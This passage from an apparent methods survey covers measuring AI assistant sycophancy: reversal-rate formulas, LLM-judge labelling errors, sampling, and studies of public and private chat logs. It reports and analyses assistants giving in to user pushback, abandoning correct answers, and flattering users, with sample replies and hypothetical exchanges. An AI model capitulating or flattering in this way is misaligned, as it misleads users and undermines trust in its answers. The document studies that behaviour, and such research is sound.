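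### Adapting a judge prompt

The prompt in Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, is a better starting point for logs because it compares m2 with m1. It gives the judge the user's claim, the assistant's initial position, the pushback and the new reply as separate parts. The judge then labels whether the assistant changed its position to agree with the user as "true", "false" or "neither". A human annotator agreed with 88% of the judge's labels on 100 examples.

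Researchers would need to change several parts of this prompt. The "neither" label covers replies that are unclear or contradict themselves, so it mixes hedges with unclear replies. It also covers replies that repeat m1 word for word, which should clearly be labelled as holding. The judge answers "true" only if the assistant accepts the user's view, so no label fits a reply that withdraws the answer or replaces it with a third one.

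Replies that don't address the disputed claim are also hard to label. Baez and colleagues give this reply as one example of a model that did not give in: "Okay, I understand you disagree. It's good to question and explore beliefs!" The model doesn't repeat its correction or withdraw it, so "unclear" would be a better label.

Baez and colleagues also shortened each reply before labelling it, keeping the text up to the statement of position and any clause that qualified it. This was useful for studying the models' internal activity, but it could hide a later change of position. A reply that opens with "You're right, it keeps for a week" may end with "although I'd still throw it out after four days", so a judge of log replies should see the whole text.

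Laban and colleagues' seven reply categories can help with replies that contain no clear answer. The categories are answer attempts, single clarifying questions, sets of several questions, general discussion, hedging, refusals and empty replies. Their "hedging" means giving several possible answers that depend on different assumptions, as in the example of the very cold fridge. It excludes a single answer with weaker wording, such as "it might last longer", so their hedging rate would not match the hedge rate defined here.

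A prompt for labelling public logs could give the judge the disputed claim and the full text of m1, u2 and m2. It could ask the judge to quote the assistant's new position, label it as a hold, hedge, reversal or unclear, and label the tone separately. The quotation would let a human reader check the label quickly.

A script can misread a correct judgement. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first run, the judge returned "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", and their script searched for "CORRECT" first. "INCORRECT" contains that word, so the script recorded every wrong answer as right. They noticed because a very small model appeared to have initially answered every trivia question correctly. A script that searches for "reversal" could make the same mistake when the label is "no reversal".

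### Calculating the reversal rate

Once each reply has a label,

reversal rate = reversals / (holds + hedges + reversals).

Suppose a study has 200 contested answers, followed by 100 holds, 30 hedges, 50 reversals and 20 unclear replies. Excluding the unclear replies, the reversal rate is 50/180, or 28%. If the researcher counts hedges as reversals, it rises to 80/180, or 44%. Leaving out hedges as well gives 50/150, or 33%.

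The formula also leaves out unclear replies, so a study should report how many there were. In this example, if every other label is right, the reversal rate would be 50/200 (25%) if all 20 unclear replies were holds or hedges, and 70/200 (35%) if they were all reversals.

Baez and colleagues' scripted test shows how large this effect can be. They collected 3,000 replies for each combination of model and topic, and left the "neither" replies out of their published rates. The table gives the share of replies in which the model gave in, recalculated under each of the three approaches.

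| Model and topic | "Neither" replies | Left out | Counted as not giving in | Counted as giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 24 | 74.0% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Gemma, opinions | 707 | 25.9% | 19.8% | 43.4% |
| Llama, facts | 322 | 33.6% | 30.0% | 40.7% |
| Llama, opinions | 591 | 44.0% | 35.3% | 55.0% |

How "neither" is treated hardly affects the rate for Gemma's replies about facts, but it more than doubles the rate for opinions. A model's position is often harder to identify when the subject is a matter of opinion, so studies should report results for facts and opinions separately.

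Counting withdrawn answers can also change a comparison between models. Aamir and Bin Adil counted a flip only when a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The flip rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B were almost the same, at 41.8% and 43.1%. But Llama also dropped its answer without clearly committing to another in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. Adding these cases gives 43.2% for Qwen and 51.4% for Llama. Publishing the separate counts lets readers make either comparison.

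### How labelling errors affect the rate

The reversal rate inherits mistakes from finding the pushback and from labelling the reply. Suppose that assistants really reverse 40% of contested answers, and that the pushback detector has a precision of 0.90. One in ten flagged turns is then a false detection, such as an ordinary follow-up question. If 5% of the replies to these turns look like reversals, the share in the flagged sample is

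0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.365, or 36.5%.

An LLM judge then labels the replies. Suppose its recall for reversals, also called sensitivity, is 0.85. Its specificity is 0.90, so it wrongly calls 10% of the other replies reversals. The study will report

0.365 × 0.85 + 0.635 × 0.10 = 0.374, or 37.4%.

This is fairly close to the true 40%, but only because the judge's errors nearly cancel out. It misses reversals worth 5.5 percentage points and adds false ones worth 6.4. Changing one or two assumptions can produce a much larger error:

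| Situation | True rate | Rate in flagged sample | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40% | 36.5% | 37.4% |
| 95% of replies to false detections look like reversals | 40% | 45.5% | 44.1% |
| The judge has sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.98 | 40% | 36.5% | 26.8% |
| Reversals are less common | 10% | 9.5% | 17.1% |

The second situation could occur if the detector often mistakes changed requirements for pushback. In the last situation, most of the reported reversals are false, even though the judge is as accurate as in the first. The errors also shrink the differences between models. If two models have true reversal rates of 10% and 40%, the reported difference is 20 points instead of 30.

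If the error rates are known, a researcher can reverse the calculation. The judge's errors come first:

(0.374 − 0.10) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.365.

Removing the false detections gives a true rate of (0.365 − 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.40. In practice, the error rates are estimates. If a researcher hand-labels 60 reversals and the judge finds 51 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 85%, but the true value could plausibly be between 76% and 94%. This uncertainty alone would put the 36.5% between 33% and 41%.

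The correction also can't account for objections that the detector missed. Suppose the detector finds 45% of all objections, and assistants reverse their answers after 40% of those but only 20% of the ones it misses. The true reversal rate is then 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 20% = 29%, but the sample would give about 40% even if every label in it were correct.

A judge may also make more errors with one model's style than with another's. Aamir and Bin Adil's word search underestimated how often both models gave in, and the size of the underestimate differed between them by about 6 points. This is larger than the 1.3-point difference between the models' flip rates, so the word search could have ranked them in the wrong order. Researchers who compare models should therefore check a hand-labelled sample from each.

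### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a small sample gives an imprecise rate. For a reversal rate of 30% in 300 independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 300) = 0.052,

so the interval runs from roughly 25% to 35%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If another model has a rate of 37%, also from 300 cases, the margin for the difference is about 7.5 points, and the two models might not differ at all.

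Contested answers from one user are rarely independent, so a common way to calculate a confidence interval for the reversal rate is a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole users instead of individual answers. If 300 contested answers come from 200 users, a computer draws 200 users at random, allowing repeats, and includes all of a user's contested answers each time it draws that user. It then calculates the reversal rate and repeats the process, typically 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval.

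Researchers can approximately resample users in WildChat by using the hashed IP addresses. In LMSYS-Chat-1M they can only resample conversations, and the confidence interval may be too narrow if some people started many conversations. The choice doesn't always matter. In Huang's study, resampling users instead of conversations left the gap between simulated and real users at 12 points.

Clustering made a larger difference in Aamir and Bin Adil's test, where each model faced four challenges to every answer. In one half of the Qwen data, the model switched to a wrong answer in 44.6% of 276 cases. Treating the cases as independent would give an interval of about 39% to 50%, but resampling the 69 questions gave 36% to 53%, about as wide as the interval from 125 independent cases.

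Small samples can also produce convincing patterns by chance. In a pilot with Qwen, Aamir and Bin Adil found that the model dropped its answer without choosing another in 5 of 24 cases when the user wrote, "Everyone I've asked says that's wrong. Could you double-check?" It never did so in 72 cases with other challenges. The difference had a plausible explanation, since a model asked to double-check might reply that it can't verify the answer. With about four times as many questions, the pattern disappeared. The model dropped its answer in only 9 of 636 cases, and 2 of those followed that challenge.

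## Telling justified corrections from capitulation

A reversal rate shows how often assistants changed a contested answer, but not how often they should have. For that, a researcher also has to know whether m1 was right, which gives four cases:

| | m2 holds | m2 reverses |
|---|---|---|
| **m1 was right** | The assistant defends a correct answer | The assistant loses a correct answer, usually through capitulation |
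| **m1 was wrong** | The assistant keeps a mistake | The assistant abandons a mistake, a justified correction |

An assistant can replace one wrong answer with another, for example by changing the number of Martian moons from three to one when Mars has two. Studies should count such replies separately, because the user still ends up with a wrong answer. Replies that only hedge the original answer also need a separate category, because hedging helps the user only if that answer was wrong.

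Two assistants can have the same reversal rate even if one mostly corrects mistakes and the other mostly abandons right answers. Suppose users contest 200 answers from each assistant, and half of each set are wrong. The first assistant reverses 50 wrong answers and 10 right ones, while the second reverses 10 wrong answers and 50 right ones. Both reverse 30% of contested answers. If every reversal of a wrong answer produces the right one, the first assistant ends up with 140 correct answers and the second with 60.

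*Room to Reconsider* gives a formula for when pushback improves accuracy overall. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. After pushback, the share of right answers is

a × (1 − k) + (1 − a) × c,

which is higher than a whenever a is below c / (c + k). The first assistant in the example has c = 0.5 and k = 0.1, so pushback helps as long as fewer than 83% of its contested answers were right to begin with. For the second, the threshold is 17%. In scripted tests of Qwen models, pushback raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 percentage points when replies could run to 1,024 tokens, so reversals did more good than harm there.

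A model that rarely gives up correct answers may simply resist changing any answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models' answers to questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the least likely to abandon a correct answer, but also the least likely to accept a correction. Grok 4.6 was similarly unlikely to abandon a correct answer but accepted many more corrections. The study subtracted the changes that occurred in a control condition where the user asserted nothing, because models sometimes change an answer for no apparent reason. Logs have no such control, so some reversals in them may have little to do with the user's objection.

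### Progressive and regressive change

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) named the two kinds of change in *SycEval*. They asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, compared the answers with reference answers, and then challenged each answer, arguing for a wrong one if the model had been right and for the right one if it had been wrong. They called a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy" and a change from right to wrong "regressive sycophancy". Both counted towards the overall sycophancy rate, and most changes were progressive.

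Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that this gives the same label to a model that gives in to pressure and one that corrects a mistake. Their benchmark has separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence. In one of their examples, a team lead claims that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the user only writes "I need you to take my side", but it should change its view if the user provides a verified message in which the colleague admits it was deliberate.

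To see how much this matters, Pulipaka and colleagues repeated part of SycEval on 400 questions with a newer model, using the strongest type of challenge, which includes a made-up citation. An LLM grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked 40 replies as having changed in correctness. The team's own judge, which reads the whole exchange, found no problem in 20 of them. The team read those 20 and found 9 valid corrections and 11 cases in which the model had kept a correct answer but the grader had misread it.

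They describe the other 20 as cases in which the model gave up a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the grader's labels. The grader labeled only 19 of the 40 changes as right to wrong, and these should include the 11 misread replies, so at most 8 of the other 20 could be lost correct answers. The choice of grader made an even larger difference. GPT-4o, which Fanous and colleagues had used, found 93 changes in the same replies. Grading errors may therefore distort the results at least as much as combining the two kinds of change.

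Pulipaka and colleagues also applied SYCON Bench's flip count to 55 conversations in which the user supplied valid new evidence. It recorded a flip in 25 of them, and their judge classified 14 of these as correct updates. This test relies on their own judge, and they don't claim its scores are ground truth. The judge's agreement with human labels on sycophancy was moderate on a held-out set of conversations (weighted kappa 0.63).

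The objection applies mainly to the combined rate, because Fanous and colleagues report progressive and regressive changes separately. But a progressive change doesn't prove the model understood its mistake. In their test, the challenger had the right answer whenever the model was wrong, so a model that agreed with every challenge would have corrected all its mistakes. Real users who object to a wrong answer often don't know the right one.

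### What the user supplied

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) deals with this by using different challenges for right and wrong answers. "Unsupported yielding" is when a model abandons a correct answer after pushback that contains no new information. "Rational updating" is when it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. These are clear cases, but users in public logs also make bare objections to wrong answers and give misleading evidence against right ones. Labelling u2 for whether it contains a reason covers all four combinations:

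| If m2 reverses | u2 only objects | u2 gives a reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **m1 was right** | Capitulation | Depends on how good the reason was |
| **m1 was wrong** | Justified by the facts, though perhaps by luck | Justified correction |

The top right cell is the most difficult. For example, an assistant might say that leftovers keep for three to four days, and the user might reply that the time printed on the packet is a week. The assistant can't inspect the packet, and the user may have misread it or be referring to an unopened one. If the assistant changes its answer, a labeller has to judge both whether the new answer is right and whether the evidence was good enough given what the assistant could know.

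"No, it keeps for a week" fits neither column, because it offers an alternative answer without a reason. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested the user's disagreement separately from the alternative answer. For short factual questions, the alternative accounted for almost all of the effect on the model's answer. Researchers should therefore record whether u2 is a bare objection, offers an alternative answer, or gives a reason.

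More detailed objections also help models fix mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into answers to difficult questions and asked two models to improve them. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of feedback raised the share of repaired answers.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
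|---|---|---|
| Says how to fix the error | +9 | +32 |
| Says what the problem is | +6 | +17 |
| Only says that the answer is wrong | +3 | +10 |

Every answer in this test contained an error, so it doesn't show how many correct answers a bare "Wrong" would have spoiled.

### Opinion, taste and advice

Many contested answers can't be checked against a correct one. If an assistant calls the ending of a user's poem strong and the user finds it sentimental, neither has made a factual error. The assistant can rewrite the ending to suit the user without capitulating, because users are the authority on their own taste. It is more suspicious if the assistant suddenly says that the ending was always weak.

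For opinions, a researcher can ask whether the reasons changed between m1 and m2. The rules in *FIGS* use this test, so they can handle the dispute about the missed deadline. But two careful readers may disagree about whether a new argument was strong enough to change the assistant's view.

Advice usually combines facts with a personal choice. Suppose an assistant recommends paying off a credit card before saving for a holiday, and the user replies that they would rather have the holiday. The assistant can help plan the trip without retracting any factual claim. But if it also says the card's interest won't matter, it has reversed a claim that a researcher can check. If researchers label the factual claims and the personal choice separately, they don't have to decide whether the advice as a whole was correct.

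Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out personal feedback by asking Gemini 3 Flash whether each piece of feedback should apply to every future user who asked the same question. The model kept 47.9% of the real feedback, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. The filter correctly removes preferences such as "make it vegan", but it could also remove legitimate corrections. For example, "I'm allergic to nuts" doesn't apply to every user, but an assistant is clearly right to withdraw a walnut recipe in response.

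### An objection is weak evidence of a mistake

Huang's WildChat data suggest that users don't object mainly to wrong answers, at least when the assistant has challenged a position they stated, so it isn't safe to assume that most reversals are justified. An LLM judge rated whether each challenge was correct. Among real users who replied, 19.3% pushed back on challenges judged correct and 23.8% on those judged incorrect.

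Dividing the second rate by the first gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly pushback points to a mistake:

23.8 / 19.3 ≈ 1.2.

A ratio of 1 would mean that pushback carried no information. Suppose 20% of an assistant's challenges are wrong, so the odds of a mistake are 20 to 80, or 0.25. After the user pushes back, the odds rise to 0.25 × 1.23 ≈ 0.31, a probability of 24%. If the user replies without pushing back, the probability falls only to 19%.

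Even this small difference may be due to chance. The 95% intervals are 16.2% to 22.5% for correct challenges and 17.8% to 29.7% for incorrect ones. These suggest that the rate for incorrect challenges is between 0.9 and 1.7 times the rate for correct ones.

The gap was larger with labels from a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5. By those labels, real users pushed back on 11 of 80 correct challenges (13.8%) and 17 of 64 incorrect ones (26.6%), a ratio of 1.9. At that ratio, an objection in the same example would raise the probability of a mistake from 20% to 33%. But with so few cases, the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 26 percentage points.

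The two judges agreed only moderately about which challenges were correct, with a kappa of 0.52. Random labelling errors shrink the difference between the two groups, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one. Nobody has checked either judge's correctness labels against human ones.

The ratio probably also varies with the kind of dispute. People whose position has just been challenged have a reason to object even when the assistant is right. Pushback was less common but more informative after the assistant endorsed a user's position. Users pushed back 7.2% of the time when the judge considered the position correct and 12.2% when it didn't, a ratio of 1.7. A programmer who runs the assistant's code and pastes the error message gives much stronger evidence of an error than either group.

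Tests with simulated users can overstate how often giving in is correct. Huang's main simulator pushed back on 21.1% of challenges judged correct and 48.8% of those judged incorrect, a ratio of 2.3. A model that reversed after every objection would therefore be right more often with these simulated users than with real ones.

### Comparing the two answers afterwards

Another approach is to check whether m2 is better than m1. Liu and colleagues did this with a reward model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. They applied it to exchanges in which an LLM judge had found negative feedback. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the reward model scored m2 higher than m1 in 58% of cases when its input included the user's feedback, but in only 25% when it didn't.

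The blind comparison is biased against m2, because the assistant wrote m2 in response to two messages and the reward model is given only the first. If the user asked for a lasagne recipe and then wanted it vegan, a lentil lasagne is a strange reply to the original request. The assistant may also have repeated only the corrected part, so that m2 is one sentence about storage while m1 is the whole recipe. If m2 includes an apology for an earlier mistake, the apology makes no sense out of context.

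In the same study, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two more replies, one using the hidden feedback and one based only on the original request. The table shows how often the reward model preferred each reply to m1, and so how much the feedback matters.

| Reply compared with m1 | LMSYS, feedback shown | LMSYS, hidden | WildChat, feedback shown | WildChat, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own m2 | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |
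| GPT-4o-mini, using the feedback | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini, original request only | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |

Hiding the feedback made little difference to replies based only on the original request, but it lowered the success rate of GPT-4o-mini's feedback-based replies by 28 points in LMSYS and 38 in WildChat. The drop for m2 was similar, which suggests that much of the drop probably comes from the comparison itself rather than from bad reversals.

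Showing the reward model the feedback creates the opposite problem. If a user wrongly insists that Mars has three moons, the model may score the agreeing reply higher. The 58% therefore can't be read as the share of justified corrections. It also covers all negative feedback, so many of the replies may not have been reversals.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that judges often fail to recognize genuine improvements. They took 1,000 answers that had received negative feedback from real users and had Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B each revise every answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it. An LLM judge that saw the feedback decided whether each revision fixed the problem. The judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54%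 for Qwen's.

These percentages depend on knowing which revisions fixed the problem. A human annotator and the judge agreed on that question with a kappa of only 0.24 for the real feedback, so some of the fixes the judge seemed to miss may not have been fixes. The percentages also can't be used to correct Liu and colleagues' results, because the revisions were new and didn't come from the logs.

The evidence from answers with inserted errors is better, because the researchers knew what the errors were and the corresponding kappa was 0.81. The judge preferred the repaired answer in 55% of cases for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. The Gemini figure still needs some caution because it comes from 205 of 2,000 cases, and wrong labels on a few per cent of the 2,000 could affect a large share of the 205.

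The judge chose the original at least 96% of the time when the inserted error was the only difference between two answers. It did worse when the answers also differed in style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that it was biased towards stylistic improvements. The harder comparison is the relevant one for real logs, where m1 and m2 usually differ in length, tone and layout.

LLM judges also share some weaknesses of the models they assess. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when the error could have been fixed without feedback, but 72.2% of the time when the feedback was needed. An LLM judge may therefore be least reliable when the user supplied information the model lacked, which is when a reversal is especially likely to be justified.

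### Better ways to decide

Researchers can get more reliable labels by limiting which disputes they judge or by using outside evidence, but every method leaves out part of the data.

| Method | How it decides | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Use only checkable questions | Compare m1 and m2 with a reliable source | Taste, most advice, and facts about the user's life |
| Run the code | Run both versions on the same input | Everything except code, and programs that need the user's files or accounts |
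| Ask experts | A specialist reads the exchange | Private facts, topics outside the specialist's field, and most of a large dataset |
| Get an independent answer | Another model answers u1 without seeing the dispute | Any information the user added in u2 |
| Abstain | Mark the reversal as undetermined | Disputes with too little evidence |

Checkable questions give the clearest results, but the two graders in the SycEval replication show that a reference answer doesn't guarantee accurate labels. A researcher working with logs also has to find the reference answer, which should match the date of the conversation because an answer that was right in 2023 may be wrong now. A rate based on these questions mostly describes short factual disputes, and assistants may behave differently when the subject is a user's relationship.

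Running code shows whether a program crashes on a given input, however confident the assistant or the user sounded. It is a weaker test of whether the program does what the user wanted. Many snippets in logs are also incomplete, and a missing library can make both the original and the revised code fail. Researchers who keep only the programs that run will overrepresent small, self-contained tasks.

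Expert labels can cover medicine, law and other subjects in which a search might mislead a layperson, but they are expensive, so samples tend to be small. Fanous and colleagues checked their grader with 20 labels from a mathematics student and 20 from a doctor. Even if the grader had matched all 20 labels in a subject, its true accuracy in that subject could plausibly have been as low as 84%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an annotator with expertise in code and mathematics, but still had to mark some examples as unfamiliar. Their annotators also found pairs of long answers too difficult to compare. Experts will probably do better if they judge only the disputed claim.

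The user's pressure can't influence an independent answer. If another model answers u1 several times and always agrees with m1, a reversal after a bare "No" looks like capitulation. The method fails when the user supplied the decisive fact. For example, a model that never saw the user's error message may repeat the same broken code. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test on real feedback, an LLM judge found that Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it.

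A researcher could add the user's evidence to u1 in neutral words and leave out the objection, as in "The packet says a week. How long does lasagne keep?" The second model can then weigh the evidence. But the question still contains the user's answer, and *Not One Belief* suggests that this alone may sway the model. A safer method is to get answers both with and without the evidence and treat the case as uncertain if they differ.

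Leaving unclear cases undetermined keeps weak guesses from becoming firm labels, but it can hide most of the difficult cases. Suppose a study labels 40 of 100 reversals as justified corrections and 20 as capitulation, and leaves 40 undetermined. Capitulation makes up a third of the 60 labeled reversals, but its share of all 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on the undetermined cases. Reporting only the one-third figure would make the result look much more certain than it is.

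## Reversal rates reported so far

No published study appears to report how often assistants hold, hedge or reverse their answers after real pushback in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareChat or ShareLM. Researchers have counted objections in these logs and scored the quality of the replies. The closest published figures measure something else, or come from a company's private logs or scripted tests.

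### What the public logs offer instead

Most log studies analyze conversations only up to u2. Huang labels how users react to being challenged, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues extract users' feedback, but neither study labels the assistant's next reply. Liu and colleagues compare m2 with m1, but their reward model scores the quality of each reply. Either a reversal or a clearer explanation of the same answer could raise the score, so the scores can't be converted into a reversal rate.

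Some of the labels in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* are closer to what a reversal study needs. Before looking for failures, Potts and Sudhof had language models tag individual WildChat turns for 63 signals, including one for a user correcting the assistant and another for the assistant acknowledging a correction. The models agreed fairly well on both, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.81. A researcher could use these tags to find corrections and the replies that followed them.

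However, an assistant can acknowledge a correction and still hold its position. Potts and Sudhof also have a category for assistants that contradict an earlier statement without admitting the change, and another for assistants that keep giving similar answers despite repeated corrections. These resemble silent reversals and repeated holds, but they cover only failures, so they leave out cases where the assistant was right to change or keep its answer.

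The way researchers find conversations can also make a rate meaningless. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) analysed 24 WildChat conversations in which users confronted the assistant about an error over several turns. In one, a user wants the driver page for a laptop and keeps getting the wrong link. The assistant never checked the link, but it finally apologizes and suggests that the link may have changed since it last checked.

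Erdal searched for users reporting trouble and for consecutive apologies from the assistant, which is a sensible way to find long disputes for close reading. But a search for apologies favours conversations in which the assistant gave in, so a reversal rate from this sample would probably be too high. A search for complaints tends to miss sycophancy, because a user who is happy to be wrongly agreed with has no reason to complain. Finding no sycophancy in such a sample would be weak evidence that it was rare in the whole log.

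Apologies may also affect which conversations continue. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT's apologies for errors were the strongest positive predictor of sustained engagement among undergraduates. The apologies may have restored trust, or the most engaged students may have been the ones who corrected ChatGPT. Either way, later turns will come disproportionately from conversations in which the assistant has apologized.

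The closest published result from a public log concerns political vocabulary. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT adopted the political wording of WildChat users. They compiled 60 pairs of terms, such as "undocumented worker" and "illegal immigrant", and scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording in each conversation from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). They excluded users who had asked for a particular political perspective, since ChatGPT would be following instructions by adopting it.

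Across 7,674 observations, a one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in ChatGPT's. Controlling for topic, model and country barely changed this estimate, and comparing conversations by the same user raised it to 0.42. This is fairly convincing evidence that ChatGPT's wording follows the user's.

This result is weak evidence about reversals, though. The 0.32 is a slope, not the rate at which ChatGPT gave in. Most of the political conversations were short, often with only one question and one reply, so there was no earlier answer to reverse. ChatGPT can also repeat a user's words while rejecting their claim. If a user asks whether voter fraud decided an election and ChatGPT replies that there is no good evidence of voter fraud, both messages get a conservative score.

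Bisbee and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger, because many users gave little sign of their politics. They may be right, but the slope also rises when answers merely repeat words from the question, so it may not be a lower limit on pandering.

A first estimate of the real reversal rate wouldn't need a very large study. Huang's main sample has about 250 user turns that the judge labelled as pushback, roughly 175 after challenges and 75 after endorsements. If researchers labelled the assistant's reply to each one and found a reversal rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Huang plans to release the conversation identifiers and labels, which would make this easier. The estimate would cover only disputes in which the user had already stated a position, and it would still depend on how accurately the judge identified pushback.

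### Pushback and sycophancy in private logs

The closest match in private data is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job.

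Another classifier tested for sycophancy based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, maintained its position when challenged, gave proportionate praise and spoke frankly. The table gives the main results.

| Conversations | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship guidance | Contains pushback | 21% |
| Other guidance, average across domains | Contains pushback | 15% |
| Guidance with pushback | Contains sycophancy | 18% |
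| Guidance without pushback | Contains sycophancy | 9% |
| All guidance | Contains sycophancy | 9% |
| Relationship guidance | Contains sycophancy | 25% |
| Spirituality guidance | Contains sycophancy | 38% |

The classifier labelled whole conversations, so the percentages don't show whether the sycophancy came before or after the pushback. The 18% therefore can't be read as the share of objections after which Claude gave in. Suppose a user describes a quarrel, and Claude immediately says the user's partner is wrong. The user replies, "You've only heard my side", and Claude gives a more balanced answer. This conversation contains both pushback and sycophancy, although the pushback made Claude less sycophantic.

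Sycophancy also includes behaviour that isn't a reversal and excludes some reversals. In 100 hypothetical conversations with one objection each, Claude flatters the user in 10 without changing its advice, capitulates in 8, and changes its advice for a good reason in another 20. The sycophancy rate is 18%, but the reversal rate is 28%. The same sycophancy rate could occur with a much higher or lower reversal rate.

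Comparing 18% with 9% is more informative, since the difference suggests that pushback and sycophancy tend to occur together. Anthropic thinks that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure, especially when it has heard only one side. This is plausible, but at least two other things could widen the gap.

The classifier's definition of sycophancy includes whether Claude maintains its position when challenged. Claude can fail this test only if someone challenges it, so conversations with pushback have an extra way to be counted as sycophantic.

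Conversation length could also explain the gap. A user who pushes back has to write at least one more message, and each further reply is another chance for Claude to be sycophantic. If every reply had a 3% chance of being sycophantic, 9% of conversations with three replies would contain sycophancy, compared with 17% of those with six. In this example, length accounts for almost the whole gap even if pushback has no effect. Comparing conversations of equal length would help test this.

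Differences in topic probably explain much less. Relationship conversations had more pushback and more sycophancy, but they made up only 12% of the total. If pushback had no effect within relationship guidance or within the other topics combined, the mix of topics alone would produce sycophancy rates of about 9.7% with pushback and 8.9% without, or about one of the nine percentage points. Differences among the other topics could explain more.

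The published percentages don't fit together exactly either. With pushback in about 16% of conversations, sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it imply an overall rate of about 10.4%, not 9%. Rounding explains part of the difference, and the 15% figure may weight small and large topics equally. The difference is too small to affect the general pattern.

The conversations are private, so outside researchers can't settle these questions or relabel the replies to calculate a reversal rate. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and checked a small number of its labels by hand, using conversations that users had given permission to review. The study is still valuable because it covers recent models and real users.

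### Replaying real conversations on newer models

Anthropic also tested newer models on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos Preview part of each conversation and graded the model's next reply. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 had about half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also improved on earlier models, and both were less sycophantic in guidance overall.

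One example closely resembles the four-turn exchange. A user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched positions after pushback. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reply judges the messages separately from the user's thoughts, so it can address the objection without changing the answer at random.

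The test uses prefilling, so the new model reads the earlier assistant's replies as its own. Anthropic expects this to make the test harder, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. For example, if an earlier reply includes the claim that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user, the new model has to contradict what looks like its own advice to give a balanced answer.

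To do well in this example, the model therefore has to reverse its position. A model that never changed its position would repeat the bad advice and look sycophantic, even though it would do well on a test that challenges correct answers. The sycophancy rate from the replay can't be used as a reversal rate, and it is probably higher than the rate in ordinary conversations.

The choice of conversations also favours newer models to some extent. If many of the shared conversations came from Opus 4.6, they were selected partly for its mistakes. Opus 4.7 would then probably do better on them even if it were no better overall, so the comparison would exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also notes that many things change between models, so it can't attribute the improvement to its new training data.

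Prefilling can also mean writing the first words of a model's reply, which can greatly change the reversal rate. In *Room to Reconsider*, OLMo-2 7B abandoned 19.7% of its correct answers after a challenge when it could write a full reply. When the researchers started the reply with "The answer is (", leaving no room for reasoning, it never changed an answer, even to correct a mistake. Of the full replies, 80% began with a concession, so the model's usual opening may have made it more likely to give in.

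Researchers outside AI companies can replay public logs instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies. An LLM judge checked these replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as fabricating facts or concealing uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with rates estimated from at least about 200,000 private ChatGPT conversations per model.

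For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the WildChat estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old. That margin is still wide for a study of reversals, since an estimate of 10% could mean a true rate of 3% or 30%. Sheahan and Carroll's 19 categories didn't include sycophancy or reversals, so the error for those could be larger or smaller.

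A researcher could adapt the method by giving a current model the original question, the older model's answer and the user's objection, and then labeling its reply. However, the current model would be responding to the older model's mistakes and might reverse answers it would never have given. This would usefully measure how it handles those disputes, but users might rarely have them with the current model.

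In WildChat exchanges with negative feedback, Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred GPT-4o-mini's feedback-based reply to the original m2 in 70% of cases when it saw the feedback and 71% when it didn't. The reward model judged the quality of the replies, not the positions they took, but the results suggest that an old m2 is a poor guide to how another model would answer the same objection.

### Rates from scripted tests

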